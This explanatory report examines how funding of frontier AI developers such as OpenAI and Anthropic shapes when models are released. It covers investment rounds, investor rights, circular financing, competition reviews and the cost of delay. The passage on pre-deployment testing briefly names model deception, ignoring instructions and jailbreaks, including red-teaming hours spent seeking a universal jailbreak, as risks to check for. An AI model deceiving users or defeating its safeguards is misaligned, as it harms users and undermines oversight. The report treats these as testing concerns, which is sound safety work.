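# Commercial investment in frontier AI and its effect on the pace of deployment

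## The money behind frontier AI and the decision to release a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, called developers, train them: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has merged with his rocket company SpaceX. The work costs far more than a young company can earn at first, so developers raise money from other companies, investment funds, lenders and, most recently, the stock market. These funders expect a return, which comes mostly from models that customers can use. People disagree about whether that expectation leads developers to release models sooner or with less testing than they otherwise would.

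### Why developers need outside capital

A developer pays for a model long before earning any revenue from it. The three large costs are training the model, running it for users, and staff. Training uses very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters to a huge body of text, code and images. Once the model is on sale, generating each answer also uses chips and electricity.

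Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The figure became public in October 2026 in its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware estimates, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, that $2.38 billion of this went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access to Claude. The remaining $5.93 billion or more, about two thirds, went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to base that spending on forecasts of growth.

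OpenAI still spends more than it takes in. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in share awards to staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic, by contrast, had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing. On these figures, Anthropic needs investors less to cover past losses than to back its contracts for future computing capacity, which total hundreds of billions of dollars.

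### Who supplies it

Many of the largest backers are corporate investors, meaning operating companies such as cloud providers and chipmakers that hold a stake in a developer and usually also sell to it or resell its models. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculated from the final prospectus that Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.6% after the company's share sale in November 2026. Both rent computing power to Anthropic and sell Claude to their cloud customers.

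Funds supply another part of the money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* lists the investment firm ICONIQ, the asset manager Fidelity, the venture capital firm Lightspeed and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar among the backers of a single Anthropic round in September 2025. OpenAI has drawn more heavily on SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* puts SoftBank's total investment at about $65 billion.

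Lenders often finance AI developers indirectly. In one arrangement that Hindustan Times describes, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced a second of $63 billion. Lenders do not share in a developer's success as shareholders do, so their concern is whether it keeps paying the rent.

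Google and Meta can pay for their models out of the earnings of much larger businesses. xAI raised its own money until it merged with SpaceX. Its last separate round was $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Even large groups go to outside investors for sums of this size. In the week of Anthropic's filing, Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion and SpaceX signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion. But their investors and lenders are backing a whole group whose ability to pay its bills does not depend on the next model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell besides their models.

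### The main funding events, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. The funding round that OpenAI completed in March 2026 was more than a hundred times as large. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) cover two steps on Anthropic's path to an IPO.

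| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | $1bn | Not disclosed | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | Lightspeed | Asianet Newsable |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $183bn | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed | Asianet Newsable |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Up to $15bn | About $350bn | Nvidia (up to $10bn), Microsoft (up to $5bn) | Business Standard |
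| February 2026 | xAI | $20bn | Not given | Humain of Saudi Arabia ($3bn) and others | Nairametrics |
| February–March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn | Amazon ($50bn), Nvidia ($30bn), SoftBank ($30bn) | Nairametrics |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | About $75bn | Not given | Public shareholders | Observer |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15bn | $1.25tn | SoftBank, MGX of Abu Dhabi, Coatue, T. Rowe Price | Asianet Newsable, Nairametrics |
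| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3bn share sale, $26bn private placement | About $1.5tn | Public shareholders; Google, Nvidia and five other companies | Observer |

OpenAI's $110 billion of February 2026 and its $122 billion of March are probably one round, though press reports often count them separately. The February valuation was $730 billion before the new money, and adding $122 billion gives the March valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic raised much more before its listing than its table rows show, since the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026 includes further rounds and the stakes that Amazon and Google built up over several years.

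Anthropic's listing was the largest share sale on record and the first by a standalone frontier developer. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the regulator on 1 June 2026 and published the full document on 26 October. As late as 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The final sale was 980 million shares at $83. Anthropic sold about 956.4 million new shares, raising $79.4 billion before fees, and its seven co-founders sold the other 23.6 million for about $2 billion.

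Alongside the public sale, seven corporate investors agreed to buy $26 billion of mostly non-voting stock at the same price. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. Google and AMD were partly carrying out earlier agreements to invest. Anthropic expected to keep about $104.8 billion from the two transactions after costs. It listed computing, infrastructure, operating expenses and hiring among the uses.

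Reports value Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion, depending on the share count and price used. Cape Fear Advisors count 13.2 billion shares after the sale, which gives $1.1 trillion at $83 a share. Staff awards, convertible notes and similar claims could raise the count to 18.1 billion, which would give $1.5 trillion at the same price. The $2 trillion figure in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* reflects early trading, when the shares opened at $111.50, before closing that day at $97.17.

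Developers and their investors often describe growth by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic announced a run rate of $5 billion in August 2025, five times its level in January, but it booked $4.6 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025. When a company is growing that fast, its run rate reflects the latest month's sales more than the money it has collected, and it falls just as quickly if customers move to a competitor's newer model.

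### From finished training to general availability

The steps from a finished training run to a product are internal use, testing, building safeguards, a limited release and a general release. Developers order these steps differently and let them overlap.

Developers tend to use a new model internally before releasing it, and outsiders see very little of this use. Engineers can write code and run experiments with the model, sometimes while testing continues. This need not change the release date, but it can speed up work on the next model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* identifies this loop, in which AI systems help build their successors, as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

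In pre-deployment testing, testers check whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it fails in ways such as deceiving users or ignoring instructions. How long this takes depends on the number of tests, how many days outside testers get, and the results. After a bad result, the developer may train the model further and then have to repeat some tests. A developer can save time by testing early versions while training continues, automating the work, or hiring more people. It can also save time by dropping tests or deciding in advance that no likely finding will delay the launch, and outsiders can't tell from the launch date alone which kind of saving it made.

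Safeguards are the controls around a model: training it to refuse certain requests, filters that screen questions and answers, and checks on who is using it. They need their own testing. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog essay, relays Anthropic's report that one such system went through more than 1,700 hours of red teaming (deliberate attack by testers) without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards whatever the request. If those hours are the total for all testers, the work would take one person about ten months full time, or twenty people about two weeks. Money can therefore shorten this step considerably, but it can't guarantee a quick repair when an attack succeeds.

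In a staged release, the developer limits a model to selected users or withholds some functions before making it generally available. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, described it as the first model the company had publicly judged too risky for public release. Around 50 partners used it to look for security flaws in software and, by Anthropic's count, found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic said it did not release the model more widely because no company, including Anthropic, yet had strong enough safeguards. Such a stage can last weeks or have no end date. It gives the developer evidence from real use and may bring in some revenue before a wider launch.

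General availability means that anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. Whether a developer can offer this depends on capacity as well as safety. Anthropic uses one shared pool of compute for research, training, customers and internal work, and according to its filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, customer demand has consistently exceeded supply. A wide launch therefore competes for chips with the training of the next model, and a developer may limit access simply because it has too few chips. More money can remove that obstacle, but only once new data centres are running. A developer can later restrict or withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) it has published, because it cannot recall the copies.

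### Delay, pause and pacing

The speed of developing a model, the date of its release and the breadth of access to it can change separately. For example, a few dozen organisations were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview while the public had no access. That limited access alone is not evidence of how fast Anthropic was working on the model's successor.

A delay is a release date later than the developer planned or could have met, whatever the cause. A pause is a temporary stop, and the term means little unless it specifies whether training, internal use or release has stopped. A developer that pauses only the release may continue training at full speed, and may even go faster if it uses the idle chips for research. Withdrawing a model already on sale is different again, because it doesn't stop work on the next one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's plans to go public,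 makes this distinction when it discusses who would have the authority to stop work on the company's next model.

Pacing means developing AI more slowly than possible, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. Racing, its opposite, means developing as fast as possible because rivals may otherwise get ahead. Pacing is harder to verify than a pause. An observer with access can check whether a training run has stopped, but to show that a company is moving more slowly than it could, the observer has to estimate how fast it could have gone.

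Investment could speed up or delay a model's release. Investors have paid for future sales, and a finished model earns nothing until it is released, while the bills for computing capacity continue, so the company has a reason to release early and widely. But the same capital also pays for testers and the chips they use, and it gives the company reserves to cover a delay. A developer with $131.7 billion in hand can afford to delay a model more easily than one that needs next month's sales to pay its staff.

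Investment can bring both a larger safety team and an earlier deadline for its work, in the same company and even for the same model. The Mythos case does not show which effect is stronger. Anthropic withheld the model from the public in April 2026, when investors valued the company at around $380 billion and it was reportedly preparing to list, so the prospect of a listing did not force a general release. But Nolan also suggested that the stance could pay off in the long run, and if caution helps to sell a company to customers and shareholders, commercial interest and restraint both favored withholding the model. The harder cases are those in which they conflict. Developers seldom publish the date on which they could have released a model, so outsiders have to infer the effect of money on timing from what delay costs developers, what their rivals are doing and how much testing they complete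 before launch.

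## What investors get in return for their money

Investors receive shares, a percentage of sales, a large customer for their chips and data centres, and the right to resell the developer's models or build them into their own products. No published investment contract sets a deadline for releasing a model, but most of these rights earn investors more once a strong new model is on sale, so investors have a reason to want one soon. A few of the rights can instead delay a release or limit which customers get it.

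### Shares, revenue shares and board seats

A shareholder gains when the company's value rises. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, after the restructuring that OpenAI (2025) announced in October. Shares alone give an investor a fairly weak reason to want faster deployment, because their value depends on many years of expected profit. A three-month delay costs a shareholder little unless rivals take the customers in the meantime. Shareholders have a stronger reason to hurry when they plan to sell, or when the developer is about to raise money at a new price.

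A revenue share gives the investor a percentage of the developer's sales as they come in. OpenAI pays Microsoft a revenue share, which is 20% according to the news site index.vn. At that rate, each $1 billion of sales that OpenAI loses by delaying deployment costs Microsoft $200 million.

A board seat would give an investor a part in launch decisions, but most of the large corporate investors don't have one. Amazon has no votes, director or board observer (someone who attends meetings without voting) at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes either. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board after the board crisis of November 2023, but gave up the position in July 2024.

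### Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, in 2019, OpenAI agreed to run its work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling the results. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a much larger investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. It also became the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's research, its products and its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. By October 2024 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in total, according to public figures compiled in the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

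Unusually, these agreements gave Microsoft rights only to technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and later systems would fall outside Microsoft's licence. OpenAI presented the clause as a way to keep such a powerful system out of ordinary commercial control. A great deal of money also depended on when the board declared AGI, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from disputing it. Press reports in late 2024 said that the companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, about $100 billion in profits, which would have put the date years away.

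In 2025 OpenAI sought Microsoft's support for turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The two companies renegotiated most of their terms at the same time, and did so again in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) published a summary of the changes.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
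|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Only technology short of AGI | To 2032, including models after AGI | To 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Where customers can use OpenAI's models | Azure | API on Azure only; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
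| Supply of computing power | Azure only; from January 2025, Microsoft has a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal; OpenAI buys $250bn more from Azure | Azure remains the main cloud |

The change in OpenAI's payments to Microsoft matters most for the speed of development. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI could end the payments by convincing the panel that it had built AGI, so it had a financial reason to build AGI early. Under the terms in force since April 2026, the payments run through 2030 regardless of what the technology can do. Quartz (2026) notes that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The cap on the payments may also weaken Microsoft's interest in early releases. The companies have not published its amount, but if OpenAI is certain to reach it before the end of 2030, a delay postpones Microsoft's income without reducing it.

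Microsoft's summary does not define "first" in the phrase "first on Azure", so Azure customers might get a model an hour or several months before Amazon's cloud customers. If Azure is not ready, OpenAI may have to delay releasing the model elsewhere, unless Microsoft declines to support it. Microsoft's former right of first refusal could also slow OpenAI, because OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order for computing power before going to another supplier.

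The 2025 agreement also allows OpenAI to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria. This is the closest any published term comes to regulating a release. It governs which models OpenAI may release in that form but does not set when.

As an investor in OpenAI, Microsoft can build OpenAI's models into its own products, and the public first used GPT-4 in one of them. Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine to a limited public on 7 February 2023. Five weeks later, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on that model. Microsoft was trying to take search customers from Google, so when people first used GPT-4 depended on Microsoft's product as well as on OpenAI's own launch.

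Microsoft has another, smaller reason to want OpenAI's models released. Under the 2025 terms, its rights to OpenAI's research, including models kept for internal use, end in 2030 at the latest, two years before its rights to products end. The same agreement freed Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate shareholder, to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so Microsoft is now also a possible rival.

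### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the investor can exchange for shares. Cape Fear Advisors found $8 billion of these in Amazon's accounts, invested between 2023 and 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, about $6.2 billion was still outstanding when Anthropic filed its S-1 and could convert into 1.84 billion shares. That is about $3.40 a share. At the listing price of $83, those shares would be worth about $153 billion.

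A noteholder has a claim to repayment if the company does badly and can take shares if it does well. Noteholders therefore have less reason to press for early sales than investors who receive a share of revenue. However, notes can make a company's losses look alarming. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 to the rising value of notes and similar instruments, which accounting rules treat as a loss for the company that issued them. The charge took no cash out of Anthropic, so it gave the company no reason to bring in sales sooner.

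Amazon agreed to limit its holding to 12% and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit. Cape Fear Advisors puts Amazon's holding after the listing at 14.6%, so either Amazon has waived its limit or the contract counts shares differently.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more with Google and Amazon than either has invested in it. Google has invested $23 billion, and Anthropic has committed to buy at least $114.5 billion of computing power from it by 2033. Amazon has invested $18 billion, and Anthropic has committed to buy at least $110 billion by 2036. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends too little with Amazon, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel that contract only if Amazon seriously breaks it.

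The cloud companies get money sooner by reselling Claude. When customers buy it through an Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account, the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put the fees for 2025 at $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales, or 16 cents per dollar. The rate may have risen since, because Anthropic's fees to sales partners of all kinds grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That would be about 35 cents per dollar of cloud sales if the three cloud companies received all of it.

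A delay to a new Claude model also delays these fees. But Amazon and Google also sell their own models, and a delay could help Google's Gemini if customers choose it instead of waiting for the new Claude. Anthropic warns in its filing that the cloud companies might favour their own models, and that they can see its prices and commercial terms.

### Money paid in instalments

Investors often promise a large sum and pay it in parts as the developer meets conditions. They could set a developer's timetable most directly by tying payments to a model's release or abilities, but most known conditions concern something else.

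In March 2025, SoftBank announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI announced on 28 October that it had completed the restructuring. SoftBank's condition set a deadline for a legal reorganisation, not for deploying products.

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems in data centres. In February 2026, Nvidia committed $30 billion, according to GeekWire.

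Amazon's financing for Anthropic also depends on data centres. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as capacity reaches agreed levels. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has to meet these milestones, while Cape Fear Advisors describes them as capacity that Amazon has to deliver. If Cape Fear Advisors is right, the condition puts no pressure on Anthropic. Google has promised Anthropic another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. A late model could put that money at risk if these are sales targets, but data-centre targets would have much less effect on when a model is released.

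Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI may have come closest to including a condition on the technology. The first $15 billion was due on 31 March 2026. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon had to pay the other $35 billion when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could pay earlier, and its obligation would lapse at the end of 2028. GeekWire found in the agreement that Amazon would have five business days to pay after OpenAI reached the milestone. The definition of the milestone is blacked out in the published copy.

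Some journalists guessed that the milestone was AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that his company was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". His answer means that reaching AGI would not end the contract, but it leaves unclear whether reaching AGI could trigger payment.

OpenAI therefore had a $35 billion incentive to reach the milestone or go public, but only for about five months. Amazon had paid the full amount by 31 July 2026, with $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion soon after, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. The investment gave Amazon about 5% of OpenAI, according to 环球网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), citing the Financial Times. *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes the payment as early, which would fit a voluntary purchase, but OpenAI may also have met the milestone.

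Two months later Altman postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as reported in Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). The postponement could have cost OpenAI far more if Amazon's $35 billion had still depended on a listing or an unmet milestone.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a company spends an investor's money on the investor's own products. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which then spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's computing power, the cloud company owns $10 billion of shares and reports $8 billion of sales, although no outside customer has yet paid for anything. FTC staff found that the partnerships they studied required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. They suggested that this requirement could reduce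 the investor's possible losses.

Amazon's agreements with OpenAI follow the pattern on a larger scale. On the day Amazon announced its $50 billion investment, OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion contract. It also agreed to use a large amount of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. GeekWire found that Amazon's obligation to pay the remaining $35 billion of its investment would have ended if the companies' collaboration agreement had ended.

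Critics argue that such deals inflate demand. Cloud companies and chipmakers report sales that they have partly financed themselves, then build more data centres because of those sales. If the final customers never buy the models, the investor loses the value of its shares and its largest customer at the same time. Defenders reply that suppliers in many industries finance their customers, and that the developer needs the computing power anyway. They consider the deals sound as long as customers outside these deals eventually pay enough for the models.

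Anthropic's accounts give the critics little support so far. It took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, well above what it spent on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI relies more on investors. In the third quarter, payments from its customers covered only about half of its spending.

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $269 billion, or four years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The investors have also planned around such purchases. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told CNBC that the company had already counted on the OpenAI partnership when it announced $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. An investor that has built data centres for a developer needs that developer to keep growing, which in practice means a steady supply of new models that customers want.

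### What the competition authorities found

The FTC study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency used its power to demand documents, so its staff saw terms the public had not seen. They found that the cloud companies held significant equity and some rights to revenue. In some cases, the companies also had board seats, exclusive arrangements or a right to be consulted. The staff's summary lists no right to set a release date, but they anonymised or combined much of what they found, and consultation rights could cover many subjects.

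FTC staff also found that the cloud companies received data on the models' performance and the developers' finances, and that some agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. An investor with that access may know, before the public does, that a finished model is awaiting release.

FTC staff said their study was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in a press release that such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

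Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none counted as a merger under UK law. It found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, meaning the ability to affect a company's policy but not dictate it. Anthropic's UK business was too small for the rules to cover Amazon's investment. The authority concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. Microsoft might therefore be able to affect when OpenAI releases a product, but OpenAI would still make the decision.

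### How investors can affect a release date without a deadline

Under the published terms, developers choose their own release dates. Amazon and OpenAI have not disclosed their milestone or their collaboration agreement, so either could contain a condition on release timing. The better-documented ways that investors influence release timing are indirect.

An investor may get the developer's technology for its own products. OpenAI agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's consumer applications. The two companies are also building a system that lets AI agents remember earlier work, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the system would launch within a few months. A public promise like that sets a rough date for a product, not for a new frontier model. But if the product needs a newer model to work well, the date becomes a deadline for the model too.

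Resale fees are probably a minor influence on companies of this size. Even if all of the $2.7 billion increase in Anthropic's partner fees went to the three cloud companies, it would be little more than 1% of Amazon's planned capital spending for the year. Renting out computing power and holding shares that rise in value are worth far more to them.

When a developer sells shares at a higher price, its earlier investors can record a gain on the shares they already own. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had raised the recorded value of its Anthropic holding because of a funding round and the conversion of some of its notes. In June 2026, estimates put that holding at $135 billion to $160 billion. A developer can ask for a higher share price when its newest model is ahead of its rivals', so it has a reason to release a strong model before it raises money, even if no investor asks it to.

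OpenAI's experience in late 2026 suggests that investors tolerate some delay. After postponing its listing, it raised $15 billion in November at a valuation almost 50% higher than in March. But unlike postponing a listing, postponing a model may lose a developer customers.

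## What it costs a company to delay a model

A developer that postpones a model loses some sales permanently and makes others later. It keeps the rest because customers continue to use its older models. How much it loses permanently depends mostly on what rivals do during the delay. Anthropic's S-1 contains the first detailed public accounts of a standalone frontier developer, so outsiders can now check part of the claim that even a few weeks' delay is very expensive.

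### The earning-period argument

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, argued in a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026) that every week of delay shortens the time a model has near the frontier, when it brings in most of its revenue. In Ball's account, a developer spends an enormous sum on training a frontier model and earns back a significant part of it in the few months after a broad release. Then rivals catch up, and competition cuts the profit on each sale.

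Ball, who was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, also argued that companies are building $100 billion data centres because they expect to sell AI services to nearly the whole world. Selling to only a hundred approved companies would not pay for them, even if the model were released on time.

Ball is right about delay only if sales are concentrated in the months after release, those months matter for repaying the model's cost, and a late start shortens the earning period instead of just moving it. Anthropic's accounts contain evidence on sales and costs, but whether the period shortens depends on other companies' release dates.

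### What Anthropic's accounts show

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, which draws on the filing of 26 October 2026. The article gives the period only as "last quarter", most likely April to June, because Anthropic had left its third-quarter revenue blank in that version of the filing, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. July to September is also possible, because an article with the same title in Hürriyet Daily News used the same wording on 16 November, after Anthropic had published its third-quarter results. The newer models would have brought in at least $9.2 billion if theוquarter was the second, or $13.6 billion if it was the third.

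Anthropic gave investors an early figure of $16.8 billion for third-quarter revenue, and its amended filing of 2 November gave the final figure as $16.96 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, when it had grown by 144%.

The 80% figure is a poor guide to what a delay would cost, though it fits Ball's claim that new models bring in most of the money. Customers who move from one Claude model to its successor count toward the 80% even if they spend no more than before. Rapid growth also raises the share, since new customers tend to start with the newest model, and Anthropic replaces its models so often that few customers have reason to use one older than six months. The figure comes from a period in which replacements kept arriving, so it doesn't show how well an ageing model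 sells when its replacement is late. Anthropic does say that each new version of Claude has raised its sales, so a late model costs it some sales.

Anthropic also earns back its spending quickly. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That comes to about $10.8 billion. In 2025, when it presumably trained many of the models it sold in those six months, it spent $7.3 billion on compute for all purposes. The comparison leaves out salaries, but it suggests that six months of sales can repay a year of computing. This supports Ball's view of how much the early months matter. It also means that a model could launch a few weeks late and still cover its cost, at least while demand grows as fast as it did in early 2026.

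Falling prices further support Ball's argument. The price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, according to Morningstar figures that TechCentral.ie cites. If the decline was steady, the price halved every four to five months. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail paid ones by about four months on average. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. A model that launches late therefore sells for less time before cheaper models can do the same work.

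### A four-week delay in three cases

This example is illustrative. Anthropic's average revenue of about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026 is real, and the other figures are assumptions. Suppose a new model would add 20% to the developer's sales, or $260 million a week, over an earning period of 26 weeks, for a total of $6.76 billion in extra revenue. Suppose also that the developer finishes the model on time but releases it four weeks late.

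If rivals wait too, customers have no better model to switch to. They keep paying $1.3 billion a week for the old model, and the new model still gets its full 26 weeks. The developer receives the extra $6.76 billion four weeks later than planned. Its only cost is the return it could have earned on that money in the meantime, about $44 million at 8.5% a year. That was roughly the yield on Anthropic's junior debt in October, according to the blogger thezvi.

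If a rival launches a better model during the four weeks, some spending moves to it. If the rival takes 10% of the old model's sales, the developer loses $130 million a week, or $520 million over the delay. The losses stop if all those customers return when the new model arrives. If half of the spending stays with the rival for the next 26 weeks, the developer loses another $1.69 billion.

The new model may also have a fixed end date, because its successor is already in training and will come out on schedule. A four-week delay then shortens the earning period from 26 weeks to 22, and the model loses 4/26, or about 15%, of its extra revenue.

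| Case | Calculation | Cost of a four-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals wait too | $6.76bn × 8.5% × 4/52 | About $44m |
| Rival launches; customers return | 4 × $130m | $520m |
| Rival launches; half the lost spending stays away | $520m + 26 × $65m | $2.2bn |
| Successor's date stays fixed | 4 × $260m | $1.04bn |

The cost of a delay depends mainly on whether customers leave and for how long. A delay of the same length costs fifty times as much when a rival keeps half the spending as when everyone waits. Losses can also add up. A developer that faces both a rival's launch and a fixed release date for its successor model would lose about $3.2 billion.

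The 15% loss applies only to the extra revenue that the new model brings, because the old model goes on earning during the delay. Taking 15% of everything the company sells in those 26 weeks would give $6.2 billion, which is six times too much. If the new model added 50% to sales instead of 20%, the loss would still be 15% of the extra revenue but would come to $2.6 billion.

The 15% estimate also depends on a model earning the same extra amount every week. In Ball's account, it earns most at the start, before rivals match it. If the extra revenue falls in a straight line from its peak to zero over 26 weeks, and rivals catch up on the same dates whether or not the developer is late, the four lost weeks are the highest-earning ones and account for about 28% of the model's extra revenue.

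It is realistic to assume a fixed release date for the successor if the developer delays only the current model's release and its researchers keep working. If the developer also pauses training, the successor is delayed too, and the current model can stay on sale for its full 26 weeks. But every later model may then be late as well, and the developer may fall behind its rivals. A long pause in development can therefore cost much more than an equally long release delay, even though it avoids the 15% loss.

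### Fixed costs and revenue that varies with use

Most of the revenue Anthropic loses in a delay comes out of its profit, because its computing bill stays almost the same. Its computing capacity "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", according to the filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic would save some partner fees and marketing, which came to about 19 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Losing $1 billion of sales would therefore reduce its profit by $800 million or more.

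Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than Anthropic has. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a research firm's profile of the company, reports that 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, which customers can reduce at any time. As of 30 September, Anthropic had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue not yet recorded. Its compute commitments for the following 12 months totaled $69.8 billion, about five times as much.

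That bill averages $1.34 billion a week, slightly more than Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter, so the company has to increase its revenue or use its reserves. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending, and could struggle to pay if demand for its products has little room left to grow.

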